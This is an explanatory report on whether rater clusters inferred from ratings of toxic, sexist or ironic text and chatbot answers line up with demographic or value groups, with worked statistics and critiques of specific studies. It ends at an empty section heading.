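# Do preference types learned from ratings match demographic or value groups?

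## What is a latent preference type, and what could it match?

Developers of AI systems depend on people to mark comments as toxic or harmless to train content filters, judge whether chatbot replies are safe, and pick the best of several answers to teach language models what people like. A rater, called an "annotator" in many papers, is anyone who labels, scores or compares texts for a dataset. Raters disagree a great deal. A latent preference type is a class of raters that a statistical model infers using only their ratings and no information about who they are. The type is "latent", or hidden, because it exists only as a pattern in the ratings. The raters an algorithm assigns to one type form a cluster.

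Other facts about raters come from asking them. A group label is a recorded attribute that many raters share, such as age band, gender, country or political leaning. Stated values are what raters report about their own values, in a questionnaire or in their own words. Researchers have to test whether clusters line up with group labels or stated values, and whether a cluster helps predict what one of its members will say next.

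### One tweet, five raters

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had five people rate each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The five-step scale ran from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic, and one not at all toxic.

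The disagreement could be noise: the tweet has a true level of toxicity, and some of the five raters misread it or clicked carelessly. If so, the remedy is to aggregate the ratings. Kumar and colleagues mostly use the median, which makes this tweet "moderately toxic". Some disagreement is noise. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety judgments of chatbot conversations and dropped 19 of the 123 raters in one part of the data, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. They still say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

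The five raters may instead differ because they belong to groups with different experiences. Kumar and colleagues asked about age, gender, sexual orientation, religion, politics and other characteristics, so anyone can check this. Group labels are also practical because they yield predictions for people who have never rated anything.

The remaining description needs no questions about identity. The same five people also all rated nineteen other comments. Perhaps the two who said "very toxic" object to any personal insult, while the one who saw nothing toxic uses the word only for attacks on whole groups of people. If many raters share one of these patterns, they form a type, which may include people of different ages, genders and parties. The drawback is that a person must rate a number of items before anyone can assign them to a type.

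The three explanations can all be true at once. One of the five raters may have misclicked while the other four split by type, and the types may depend partly on age.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Choices between chatbot answers need a little more machinery. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which the rater preferred. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score; developers train it on preference pairs, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, write in essentially this form:

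$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers, and r is the score. If the two answers score equally, there is a 50% chance that the rater prefers y⁺. The chance rises to 73% if y⁺ scores 1 point higher than y⁻, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher.

Pairwise data depends only on the difference between a person's scores. If one person scores every answer ten points higher than another does, the two produce identical pairs. Rating style (how a rater uses the scale, apart from how they rank the items) therefore has little effect on pairwise data. It does affect toxicity labels, where being quick to say "toxic" shifts every rating a person gives.

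The formula also has a single r for everybody. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer wishes them strength from their faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Suppose half of all raters always want the first answer and half always want the second. A single reward model fits these ratings best by scoring the two answers equally, as it would if every rater were indifferent. More generally, if a share q of raters chooses one answer, its fitted lead over the other is ln(q/(1−q)). A lead of 1 could mean that 73% of raters firmly prefer that answer, or that every rater picks it 73% of the time. Types are an attempt to distinguish these two cases.

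### Three ways to infer types

The simplest way to find preference types is to cluster raters by their labels. If everyone has judged the same items, an algorithm can group raters who gave similar answers. If not, researchers first summarise each rater's answers in a few numbers. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, did this with EXIST 2024, a collection of tweets that raters marked as sexist or not. They used the share of tweets a rater marks as sexist, how often the rater agrees with the majority, and the entropy of the rater's answers (how evenly yes and no are balanced). They then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k compact clusters. The share of yes answers determines the entropy, so these three numbers contain only two separate measurements, and neither records which tweets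 a rater objects to. Choosing the number of clusters also takes some judgment. For the Spanish raters, a standard compactness score favoured two clusters over three (0.465 against 0.349), but one of the two would have included people who marked anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets as sexist, and Mohammadi and colleagues chose three.

A mixture model starts from the assumption that there are K reward functions in the population and that each rater belongs to one of them. If π_k is the share of raters of type k, the probability of all the choices that a rater u makes is

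$$P(\text{choices of } u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+) - r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability that u belongs to each type. Take two equally common types, one of which picks faith-affirming answers 73% of the time and the other 27%. A single faith-affirming choice makes the first type 73% likely; three in a row make it 95% likely. There are close relatives of this model. LoRe, a method from 2025 that Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, take as their starting point, gives each rater non-negative weights over K shared reward directions, with the weights adding up to one. A rater with all the weight on one direction is a pure type, and everyone else is a blend. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a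 language model write value profiles, short texts that describe the values a person's past ratings suggest. They then pick a handful of profiles and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's own answers.

It is also possible to start with individuals and look for types afterwards. In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, an answer's score for a given rater is the dot product of two lists of numbers. One list encodes the prompt and the answer. The other describes rater u:

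$$d_u = V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here the columns of V are reward directions that all raters share, w̄ holds the weights common to the population, and δ_u is the term fitted to one rater's own data. Weights may be negative, so one rater can penalise what another rewards. Once every rater has a weight vector, an algorithm can cluster the vectors. However, Eldagla and colleagues point out that replacing V by VR and every weight vector w by R⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix R, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Distances between raw weight vectors are therefore partly arbitrary, and so are clusters built on them. The products V(w̄ + δ_u) do not change, so they are safer to cluster.

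Not every cluster of raters is a latent preference type. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) ran k-means on people who had rated offensive comments, but it clustered them by their answers to a questionnaire about morality, so the clusters represent stated values.

### Three claims to keep apart

If a study finds four clusters of raters, the weakest claim it could make is that types and groups are associated, for example that one cluster contains more women or more Brazilians than expected by chance. Testing this requires only the cluster assignments, the group labels and a statistic of association. With 17,280 raters, the test will detect associations too small to matter, while with 104 it can miss fairly large ones.

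Whether types predict ratings better than groups do is a separate question from whether types match groups. Testing it requires ratings that were held out of training. Types have an advantage because they are based on the person's own earlier ratings, while an age band is not, so a fair comparison should report how many ratings were used to assign each person a type. A link between types and groups doesn't show which predicts better. A cluster could consist mostly of young people and still predict far better than age does, because it leaves out young people who rate differently and includes older people who rate the same way. Clusters may also have no link to any group and no predictive power, since k-means returns k clusters even from pure noise.

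The claim that a type reflects shared values is the hardest to support. People can rate alike because they care about the same things, but also because they are equally rushed, read the question the same way, or received the same instructions. Davani and colleagues gave half their raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use their own, so clustering those ratings might produce two "types" that differ only in whether they were given the definition. The EXIST raters worked from guidelines by gender experts, according to *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024), and such guidelines may suppress some differences in values. Showing that a type reflects values requires evidence about raters' values from outside the ratings, which only some datasets have.

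### The datasets

Seven datasets link individual ratings to facts about the raters. One not yet mentioned is PRISM, in which people from 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment. OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled from 15 Pew Research Center opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, contains no ratings of AI output. This report uses it as the source of survey opinions. DICES has two parts, each named for the number of conversations it contains.

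| Dataset | Task | Raters | Ratings per rater | Same items? | Attributes | Stated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Score chatbot answers from 1 to 100 | 1,500 | Median 19 comparisons in 6 conversations | No, raters write their own prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Values in own words; instructions for an ideal AI; importance scores for traits of answers |
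| Community Alignment | Choose the best of four answers | 3,603 | Median 67 comparisons in 26 conversations | Partly: 2,582 prompts have 10 or more raters | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, country | Written reasons for 44% of choices |
| DICES-350 | Judge whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 350 | Yes, all of them | Age group, gender, ethnicity | None |
| DICES-990 | As above | 173 (160 after quality checks) | About 420 | Partly: about 70 raters per conversation | Country, age group, gender, ethnicity, education | None |
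| OpinionQA | Answer multiple-choice opinion questions | Thousands per poll | About 100 per poll | Largely, within a poll | Party, ideology, age, education, income, religion, marital status and others | The answers are themselves opinions |
| EXIST 2024 | Mark tweets as sexist or not | 348 English, 390 Spanish | About 57 | Only within blocks of six raters | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, country | None |
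| Kumar and colleagues | Rate the toxicity of comments | 17,280 | 20 per survey | Only within sets of five raters | Gender, age, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ status, politics, importance of religion, parenthood, education | Attitudes to technology and toxic content; experience of harassment |
| D3CODE | Rate the offensiveness of comments | 4,309 | 40 | Partly: at least 24 raters per comment | Country, gender, age, socio-economic status | Questionnaire on six moral foundations |

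The PRISM medians are from Zhang and colleagues. The figure of 420 is the total number of ratings divided by the number of raters. The education variable in DICES-990 appears in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data. The Kumar data has five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, which averages about 31 per person, so some people must have taken the survey more than once. Sorensen and colleagues use 864 of these raters, who average about 43 ratings each. For OpinionQA, they use a single poll with about 10,000 respondents and 77 questions.

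### Why shared items and ratings per rater matter

When two people rate the same items, any difference between their answers comes from the people or from noise, but when they rate different items, it may also come from the items. In EXIST, for example, the English raters fall into 58 blocks of six, and no tweet appears in more than one block. A rater who marks 64% of tweets as sexist may be strict, or may have been given a block with more sexist tweets. In D3CODE, there are 4,554 comments and each person sees 40, so if the comments went out at random, two raters would share about a third of a comment on average, which is too little to compare them label by label.

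PRISM goes furthest in this direction because every rater wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that what people ask about depends partly on who they are. A model can still connect two raters' choices through the text, by learning that both prefer shorter or more cautious answers. The type then depends on which features of the text the model can detect.

The preferences that ratings can reveal also depend on the answers offered. If no answer to the grieving user mentions faith, nobody can reveal a preference for faith. Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to address this problem. For each conversation's opening prompt, one language model wrote three answers together, with instructions to make them express different values. A fourth answer came from a model's default behaviour. In PRISM, up to four different models answer the opening prompt, but in every later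 turn the rater compares two replies from the model they chose, and those replies are more alike. The median PRISM rater has six conversations, and so makes only about six comparisons between models.

The number of ratings per person also limits how accurately people can be assigned to types. Suppose someone would mark 42% of all tweets as sexist, about the average for the English EXIST raters. If they rate 57 tweets, the share they mark as sexist will be within about 13 percentage points of 42% in 95% of cases. The margin is 22 points for 20 items and about 5 for the 350 conversations in DICES. In the English clusters of Mohammadi and colleagues, people marked an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist, so chance alone will put a fair number of people near the boundaries in the wrong cluster.

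Assigning a person to a type takes more comparisons when the types differ only slightly. In the mixture example, three choices were enough because the two types disagreed strongly. If one type picks faith-affirming answers 55% of the time and the other 45%, placing a person with 95% confidence requires 15 more choices in one direction than in the other, which takes a typical member of either type about 150 comparisons. The median PRISM rater has 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment rater has 67, and some of those have to be set aside for testing. If a study finds no types in such data, there may be none, or they may differ too little to detect with this many comparisons.

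DICES-350 has the opposite weakness. Its raters are very well measured, but only 104 remain after the quality checks, in five ethnic groups of 13 to 25 people. Dividing them into four clusters as well leaves an average of about five people in each combination of cluster and ethnicity.

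## How is a match between types and groups measured?

Once an algorithm has assigned raters to types, a researcher can make a table of how many members of each group fall into each type. Most measures in this literature reduce that table to one number. Different measures can give very different impressions of the same data, so it helps to compare them on one invented example.

### Four measures on one table

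Suppose that 600 of 1,000 raters are type 1 and 400 are type 2, and that groups A and B each have 500 raters.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 330 | 170 | 500 |
| Group B | 270 | 230 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

If type and group were unrelated, each group should have about 300 raters of type 1 and 200 of type 2. The chi-squared statistic takes the gap between each observed count O and expected count E, squares it, divides by E, and adds up the results:

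$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{30^2}{300} + \frac{30^2}{300} + \frac{30^2}{200} + \frac{30^2}{200} = 15.0$$

A χ² this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 10,000 tables (p ≈ 0.0001), so the association is almost certainly real. However, χ² grows with the number of raters. With the same percentages and only 104 raters, as in DICES-350 after quality checks, χ² would be 1.6 and p 0.21. With the 17,280 raters of Kumar and colleagues, a gap of just 1.5 percentage points between two equal groups would be statistically significant.

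Cramér's V takes out the sample size. For N raters in a table with r rows and c columns,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Here V is 0.12.

Neither number shows whether the group label helps in guessing a person's type. In this case it doesn't, because most people in both groups are type 1 (66% of group A and 54% of group B). The best guess is therefore type 1 for everybody, which is right 60% of the time with or without the labels. The label still carries some information. Someone who recruits 100 people from group A should expect 66 of type 1 rather than 60, and someone who knows a rater's type can guess their group correctly 56% of the time instead of 50%.

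The adjusted Rand index treats the groups and the types as two ways of sorting the same people. It looks at every possible pair of raters and counts how often the two sortings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. In the example they agree on 50.67% of pairs, while unrelated sortings with the same sizes would agree on 50.00%. The index rescales the result so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

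$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0.5067 - 0.5000}{1 - 0.5000} \approx 0.013$$

The adjusted Rand index can understate a match when there are more types than groups. Suppose there are four types of equal size, with types 1 and 2 making up group A and types 3 and 4 making up group B. A person's type then determines their group, so V is 1. But the adjusted Rand index is only 0.50, because about half the pairs of people within each group belong to different types.

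The index works better for comparing two clusterings, which is how Mohammadi and colleagues use it. They reran k-means on the EXIST raters without the share of tweets each person marks as sexist, keeping only agreement with the majority and entropy. Someone who marks 20% of tweets as sexist has the same entropy as someone who marks 80%, so the new clusters could mix lenient raters with strict ones. With three clusters in both the old and new clusterings, the index between them was 0.711 for the English raters and 0.142 for the Spanish raters. Whether the Spanish clusters match a demographic group may therefore depend heavily on which features are used for clustering.

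Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the demographic make-up of the clusters. If cluster k holds a share π_k of the raters and has the demographic distribution P_k, then

$$\text{JSD} = \sum_k \pi_k \, D(P_k \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \sum_k \pi_k P_k, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{P(g)}{M(g)}$$

M is the make-up of the whole pool, so the divergence is zero when every cluster has the same mix as the pool. In the example, type 1 is 55% group A and type 2 is 42.5% group A, so the divergence is 0.011 bits. If there were two equal-sized groups and each cluster contained raters from only one of them, it would be 1 bit. Multiplying 0.011 bits by 2N ln 2 gives about 15, which is also the chi-squared value, so for a table like this the divergence is close to a rescaled chi-squared.

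In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) calculated this divergence for raters in two hate-speech datasets. For each label a rater gave, they took the distance between a language model's prediction and that label, then subtracted the distance between the prediction and the majority label. They represented each rater by a histogram of these differences and used k-means to sort the histograms into four clusters, repeating this for 11 models. These clusters are unusual because they depend on the model as well as the rater, so a high divergence means that the model's errors vary with raters' demographics. They chose four clusters because they had four demographic groups (white and non-white men and women), but k-means does not ensure that the clusters correspond to those groups.

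### Explained variance and the ecological fallacy

When the outcome is a number, such as a toxicity score, researchers can calculate explained variance. For a grouping variable it is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where n_g is the size of group g, ȳ_g is its mean and ȳ is the overall mean. Take two equal groups whose ratings follow bell curves of the same width, with means half a standard deviation apart. Each group mean lies 0.25 standard deviations from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.0625. The variance within groups is 1, and η² is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 0.06. Knowing a person's group reduces the typical error in predicting their rating by only 3%. To guess the group from one rating, the best rule is to choose the higher-scoring group whenever the rating is above the midpoint, and this is right about 60% of the time.

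The same difference of half a standard deviation is easy to see in averages. If a researcher averages the ratings of 100 people from each group, the higher-scoring group will have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. But if the researcher picks one person from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group will give the higher rating 36% of the time.

The ecological fallacy is the inference from group averages to individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to modelling raters and credits it to a 1950 paper by Robinson. In the paper's example, white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every white rater. In the first worked example, the fallacy would be to call type 1 "the group A type" and treat everyone in group A as type 1, although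 170 people in group A are type 2 and 270 people in group B are type 1.

A group difference with a small η² can still matter. Suppose people want a comment removed when they rate it more than one standard deviation above the lower-scoring group's mean. Then 16% of the lower-scoring group and 31% of the higher-scoring group would want it removed. A company that recruited all its raters from one group would set its filter quite differently than if it had recruited them from the other.

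η² also depends on what counts as one observation. In the example, suppose that 20% of the variance within groups reflects lasting differences between people, while the other 80% comes from changes between one rating and the next. If a researcher averages enough ratings per person to remove that 80%, η² rises from 0.06 to 0.24, even though the groups are exactly as far apart as before. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, explains variance in numbers fitted to each PRISM rater, and his finding that gender has an η² of 0.018 for a rater's baseline score therefore can't be compared directly with an η² for single ratings.

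### How false matches arise

V, η² and Jensen-Shannon divergence are almost never zero in a sample, even when types and groups are unrelated. With 104 raters, four clusters and five ethnic groups, V averages about 0.2 by chance, and the ethnic groups explain on average about 4% of the variance in any rater-level number. With 100 raters, four clusters and four groups, the average divergence by chance is 0.065 bits, six times the value in the worked example. The highest V that Mohammadi and colleagues found in EXIST was a non-significant 0.13 for ethnicity, not far above the 0.11 expected by chance with 348 raters, three clusters and five ethnic categories. Some formulas subtract the chance component from V. More generally, shuffling the group labels among the raters a few thousand times shows how often chance gives a value as large as the real one.

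Shuffling also helps when clusters are small. The usual chi-squared p-value is an approximation, and a common rule is to trust it only if the expected counts are at least 5. If DICES-350 is split into four equal clusters, the expected counts for its smallest ethnic group are below 5.

Testing many attributes can also produce false matches. Raj tested two fitted numbers per rater against six attributes. If twelve such tests were independent and there were no real associations, there would be a 46% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. Raj applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The same problem arises in a regression with many demographic terms. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), a study of offensiveness ratings, reports lower scores from people aged 45–49 with p = 0.048, which wouldn't be significant after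 correcting for even two tests. Its estimate that Hispanic or Latino raters score comments 0.41 points lower than the baseline racial group, with p below 0.001, is much less vulnerable to this problem.

Another problem with that regression is that its 13,036 ratings come from only 262 people, and someone who rates harshly once will probably do so again. If personal averages within each gender had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points, a comparison of 131 women with 131 men would have a standard error of about 0.04, but the published standard error for women is 0.02. Unless the standard deviation is smaller than 0.3, the regression treats repeated ratings by one person as independent evidence, which makes small group differences look too certain.

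Groups can also appear to differ only because they rated different items, as people in separate EXIST blocks did. Partly for this reason, Mohammadi and colleagues left tweet content out of their clustering, since it would have sorted people by block. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) avoids the problem by comparing groups only on items that both groups labelled, and finds that young raters and non-native speakers are less likely to mark comments as attacking, aggressive or toxic. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* instead includes the item in the regression, which compares each rating with other ratings of the same comment and keeps more of the data.

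Descriptions of clusters can mislead even without a statistical test. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) clusters raters and then lists the most common value in each cluster for seven attributes, including age, income, education and politics. As a note in the paper points out, there may be no member who has all the listed values, even though the list reads like a description of one person. If 60% of a cluster are women, 60% are under 35 and 60% are liberal, then only 22% are young liberal women if the three attributes are independent, and possibly none are. A list of common values also partly repeats the make-up of the whole pool. About 75% of EXIST raters identify as white, so a cluster that is 75% white is no evidence of a link between the cluster and race. *You Are What You Annotate* adjusts for this by reweighting the counts. But if rare attributes get a large weight, two raters from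 a group of only three can determine how a whole cluster is described.

### How real matches go unnoticed

V can be low even when a small group matches a type perfectly. If 1,000 raters are divided equally between two types, and a minority of 20 are all type 1, V is 0.14. That is hardly more than the 0.12 in the first example, where the label didn't improve anyone's guess. Here the label predicts type with certainty for the minority, but V is low because the other 980 people are divided almost evenly, so it helps to report the percentages for each group next to any single measure.

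Uncertain assignment also hides associations. In the first example, the true shares of type 1 are 66% in group A and 54% in group B. If each rater has too few ratings to be placed reliably, and the algorithm puts 20% of people in the wrong type regardless of their group, the observed shares become 59.6% and 52.4%. The gap falls from 12 points to 7.2, and χ² falls from 15.0 to 5.3. If 30% are in the wrong type, χ² is 2.3 and the association is no longer significant. Errors can also create an association if they are more common in one group. For example, if one group's members rated fewer items, their percentages will be more extreme by chance, and more of them will end up in the outer clusters.

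η² suffers from the same dilution. For a PRISM rater with six scores, the fewest that Raj allows, his estimates imply that noise makes up as much as 44% of the variance in fitted baselines. No group label could explain that part.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a match with a combination of attributes. Suppose 70% of young women and of older men are type 1, compared to 30% of older women and of young men, with 250 people in each of the four combinations. Then half of each gender and half of each age group are type 1, so chi-squared is exactly zero for both gender and age. Across all four combinations, chi-squared is 160 and V is 0.40. Orlikowski and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. They suggest that single attributes may be too coarse because being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

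Groups quickly become very small when demographic traits are combined. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts EXIST raters by gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together, after removing the rare combinations. Among the English raters there are 25 white women aged 18–22 in Europe with a high-school education, but only four Black women over 45 in Africa with a bachelor's degree, and one Latina over 45 in the Americas with a high-school education. Groups of one or four people are too small for any test to establish how they divide into three clusters.

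### Testing afterwards, or putting attributes in the model

Researchers can apply all of these measures after clustering. They infer types from ratings alone, assign each person to the most probable type, and then test the assignments against age, gender and so on. Because the attributes aren't used to infer the types, any match is a finding about the ratings. However, this procedure treats a person who is 51% likely to be type 1 the same as a person who is 99% likely, which weakens associations in the way just described. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rate. With two types and an error rate e that is the same in both directions and both groups, the true gap equals the observed gap divided by (1 − 2e). An observed gap of 7.2 points with e = 0.2 therefore gives 7.2/0.6, the original 12 points.

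The alternative is to let attributes predict type membership inside the mixture model. The population share π_k becomes a probability that depends on rater u's attributes z_u:

$$\pi_k(z_u) = \frac{\exp(a_k + b_k \cdot z_u)}{\sum_{j} \exp(a_j + b_j \cdot z_u)}$$

The rest of the model stays the same. If all the b coefficients are zero, type does not depend on group labels. The model estimates the coefficients and the types together, so it doesn't have to assign a rater whose type is uncertain to a single type, and raters with few ratings have less influence on the estimates. It can test several attributes at once, but it includes combinations of them only if the researcher adds terms for them. With separate terms for age and gender alone, it would miss the young women and older men in the example above.

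Such a model also shows how much evidence a group label gives about a person's type, compared with ratings. In the first example, the odds of being type 1 are 1.65 times as high for someone in group A as for someone in group B. If type 1 picks one of two answers 73% of the time and the other type picks it 27% of the time, seeing someone pick it once multiplies their odds of being type 1 by 2.7. The difference between the groups is then equivalent to about half a choice. If the types pick the answer 55% and 45% of the time, the difference is equivalent to two and a half choices. The label matters most for people who have rated little or nothing.

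But the attributes now help to define the types. When each person has few ratings, the model can assign people to types largely by their demographics, so presenting the resulting overlap between types and groups as a discovery would be circular. Strictly, these classes are no longer latent preference types, since they don't come from ratings alone. The model also assumes that a person's group makes no further difference to their choices once their type is known. If young and old members of type 1 do choose differently, the model may distort the types to account for the difference.

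A model can include groups without types. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* treats each rater's bias as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the groups they belong to, and a random individual remainder, and tests whether the group effects are equal. Orlikowski and colleagues built a neural version for 5,002 of the raters in the Kumar data. A shared language model reads each comment, and every rater has a final layer trained on their own labels. They inserted a layer for each demographic group between the two. Extra layers could improve predictions even if the demographic information didn't, so as a control they shuffled people among the groups while keeping the group sizes the same.

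For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 on macro F1 (an accuracy measure that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight) without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. None of the differences were significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The test was very unlikely to detect differences for small groups. For example, the sample included only 23 non-binary raters, and the model's scores for them varied by about 7 points from run to run. Every model in the comparison also had a per-person layer, trained on an average of about 22 ratings. So group labels added little to what the model could learn from a person's own ratings, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would help with someone who has never rated anything.

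## Do clusters of raters match demographic or political groups?

In ratings of sexist, ironic or hateful text, researchers have found few clusters of raters that match a demographic group. Clusters that lean towards one political side are easier to find when the texts are about politics. However, most of the studies were unlikely to detect a moderate match, and some grouped raters in ways that could create or hide one.

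### Sexism ratings

The most direct test uses the EXIST 2024 tweets. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the English raters and the Spanish raters into three clusters each, based on the share of tweets a person marked as sexist (the yes-rate), agreement with the majority, and entropy.

| Cluster | Raters | Yes-rate | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 75 | 22% | 87% |
| English 2 | 224 | 44% | 87% |
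| English 3 | 49 | 64% | 72% |
| Spanish 1 | 67 | 27% | 78% |
| Spanish 2 | 234 | 47% | 87% |
| Spanish 3 | 89 | 68% | 84% |

Mohammadi and colleagues then tested the English clusters against gender, age, ethnicity, education and country, one attribute at a time, and none of the chi-squared tests was significant. Cramér's V was 0.13 for ethnicity, as mentioned earlier, and below 0.07 for gender and age. Chance alone gives an average of about 0.07 for gender. They conclude that a system built on demographic groups would put together people who disagree and separate people who agree.

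The tests rule out a strong match but not a modest one. Suppose women really do mark 4 percentage points more tweets as sexist than men. The cluster figures imply that English yes-rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the clusters were slices of a bell curve, the lowest would contain about 25% of the men and 18% of the women, and the highest about 11% of the men and 17% of the women. With 174 people of each gender, a chi-squared test would detect the gender difference only about four times in ten. Comparing the average yes-rates of men and women directly would detect it more often, about two times in three, because clustering discards differences between people in the same cluster.

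The division into 58 separate blocks is a more serious weakness, because a rater's leniency is hard to separate from the content of the tweets they rated. A rater's agreement with the majority also depends on the block, since the majority comes from the same six people.

The published counts suggest that the clusters partly reflect the blocks. Mohammadi and colleagues list which clusters appear among the six raters of each tweet. For 57 tweets, one whole block, all six raters belong to the lowest English cluster. That cluster contains only 22% of raters, so if blocks made no difference, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 58 blocks would be about 1 in 200. The counts also imply that 17 blocks contain members of all three clusters, while we would expect about 25 if clusters and blocks were unrelated. A shortfall this large would occur by chance only a few percent of the time.

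This probably didn't create or hide a large gender effect. There were 174 men and 174 women, so each block probably had three of each. If so, a block with little sexism lowers the yes-rates of both genders equally. But differences between blocks add noise to everyone's cluster assignment. Rating only 57 tweets adds more noise, which accounts for about a sixth of the variance in yes-rates. Both sources of noise make a real association harder to detect. Measuring each person's yes-rate relative to the other five people in the block would remove most of the noise from block differences.

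The features also leave out which tweets a person finds sexist. Imagine two people in the same block who each mark 25 tweets as sexist. One marks jokes about women's driving, and the other instead marks tweets about how women should dress. They have the same yes-rate and entropy, and they could easily have the same rate of agreement with the majority. If men and women differed mainly in which tweets they objected to, these clusters would not show it. The finding is therefore about rating style, and it is that how strict English-speaking raters are and how closely they follow the majority have no detectable link to who they are.

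### Older studies of hate speech and irony

Several years before the EXIST study, Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021), in *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, developed a method for clustering raters to find shared perspectives in English and Italian hate-speech data. They report that the method confirmed what they already knew about some raters' backgrounds. They also found perspectives that were especially sensitive to xenophobia, islamophobia or homophobia. Recovering a known division is a positive result, but it doesn't show how often clusters would follow demographic groups in an ordinary pool of raters.

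In 2023, Lo and Basile's *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives* reported a mixed result for an ordinary pool of raters. It clustered 74 people who had judged whether replies on Reddit and Twitter were ironic. About 15 raters came from each of five countries: Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person labelled around 200 of the 3,000 replies.

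Lo and Basile measured similarity between raters in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the items both people labelled, corrected for chance. Kernel PCA compresses each person's full set of labels, including the gaps, into 60 numbers. For each method, they repeatedly merged the most similar clusters of raters, stopping at five clusters for alpha and four for kernel PCA. They then compared the clusters with groupings by gender, nationality and generation using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

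| Similarity measure | Clusters | Gender | Nationality | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 5 | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Kernel PCA | 4 | −0.001 | 0.104 | −0.004 |

Only nationality with kernel PCA stands out. Judging from the cluster sizes, shuffling the country labels would typically move the index by about 0.02, so 0.104 is very unlikely to be chance. The match is still weak. An index of 0.104 means that roughly 208 of the pool's approximately 510 same-country pairs share a cluster, compared with 155 expected by chance. The gender index of 0.030 is about two standard deviations from zero, which is borderline given that Lo and Basile made six comparisons.

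The match with nationality may come from the way kernel PCA treats gaps. Lo and Basile coded "ironic" as 01, "not ironic" as 10 and a missing label as 00. They then used cosine similarity, which for data coded this way is

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{\text{number of items on which } u \text{ and } v \text{ gave the same label}}{\sqrt{n_u n_v}}$$

where n_u and n_v are the numbers of items each person labelled. With 200 labels each, two people who share 10 items and agree on 9 have a similarity of 0.045. Two people who share 20 items and agree on only 12 have a similarity of 0.060. The measure thus treats the second pair as more alike, although they agree less often. If people from the same country tended to receive the same replies, they would end up in the same cluster even if their views of irony had nothing in common. The match disappears with alpha, which ignores items that only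 one person labelled.

But alpha may have been too noisy to detect a real national difference. The number of labels per reply implies that an average pair of raters had only about ten items in common. Lo and Basile set agreement to zero for the 82 pairs that had none. They set alpha to 1 for another 158 pairs, where it was undefined because both raters gave the same single label to every item they shared. Since most replies aren't ironic, these pairs are most likely people who rarely see irony, and setting their alpha to 1 makes them more likely to end up in the same cluster. Two of the five resulting clusters marked 17% and 20% of replies as ironic, and two others marked about 44%. Rating style therefore plays a part in these clusters too.

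### Clusters built from label counts and model errors

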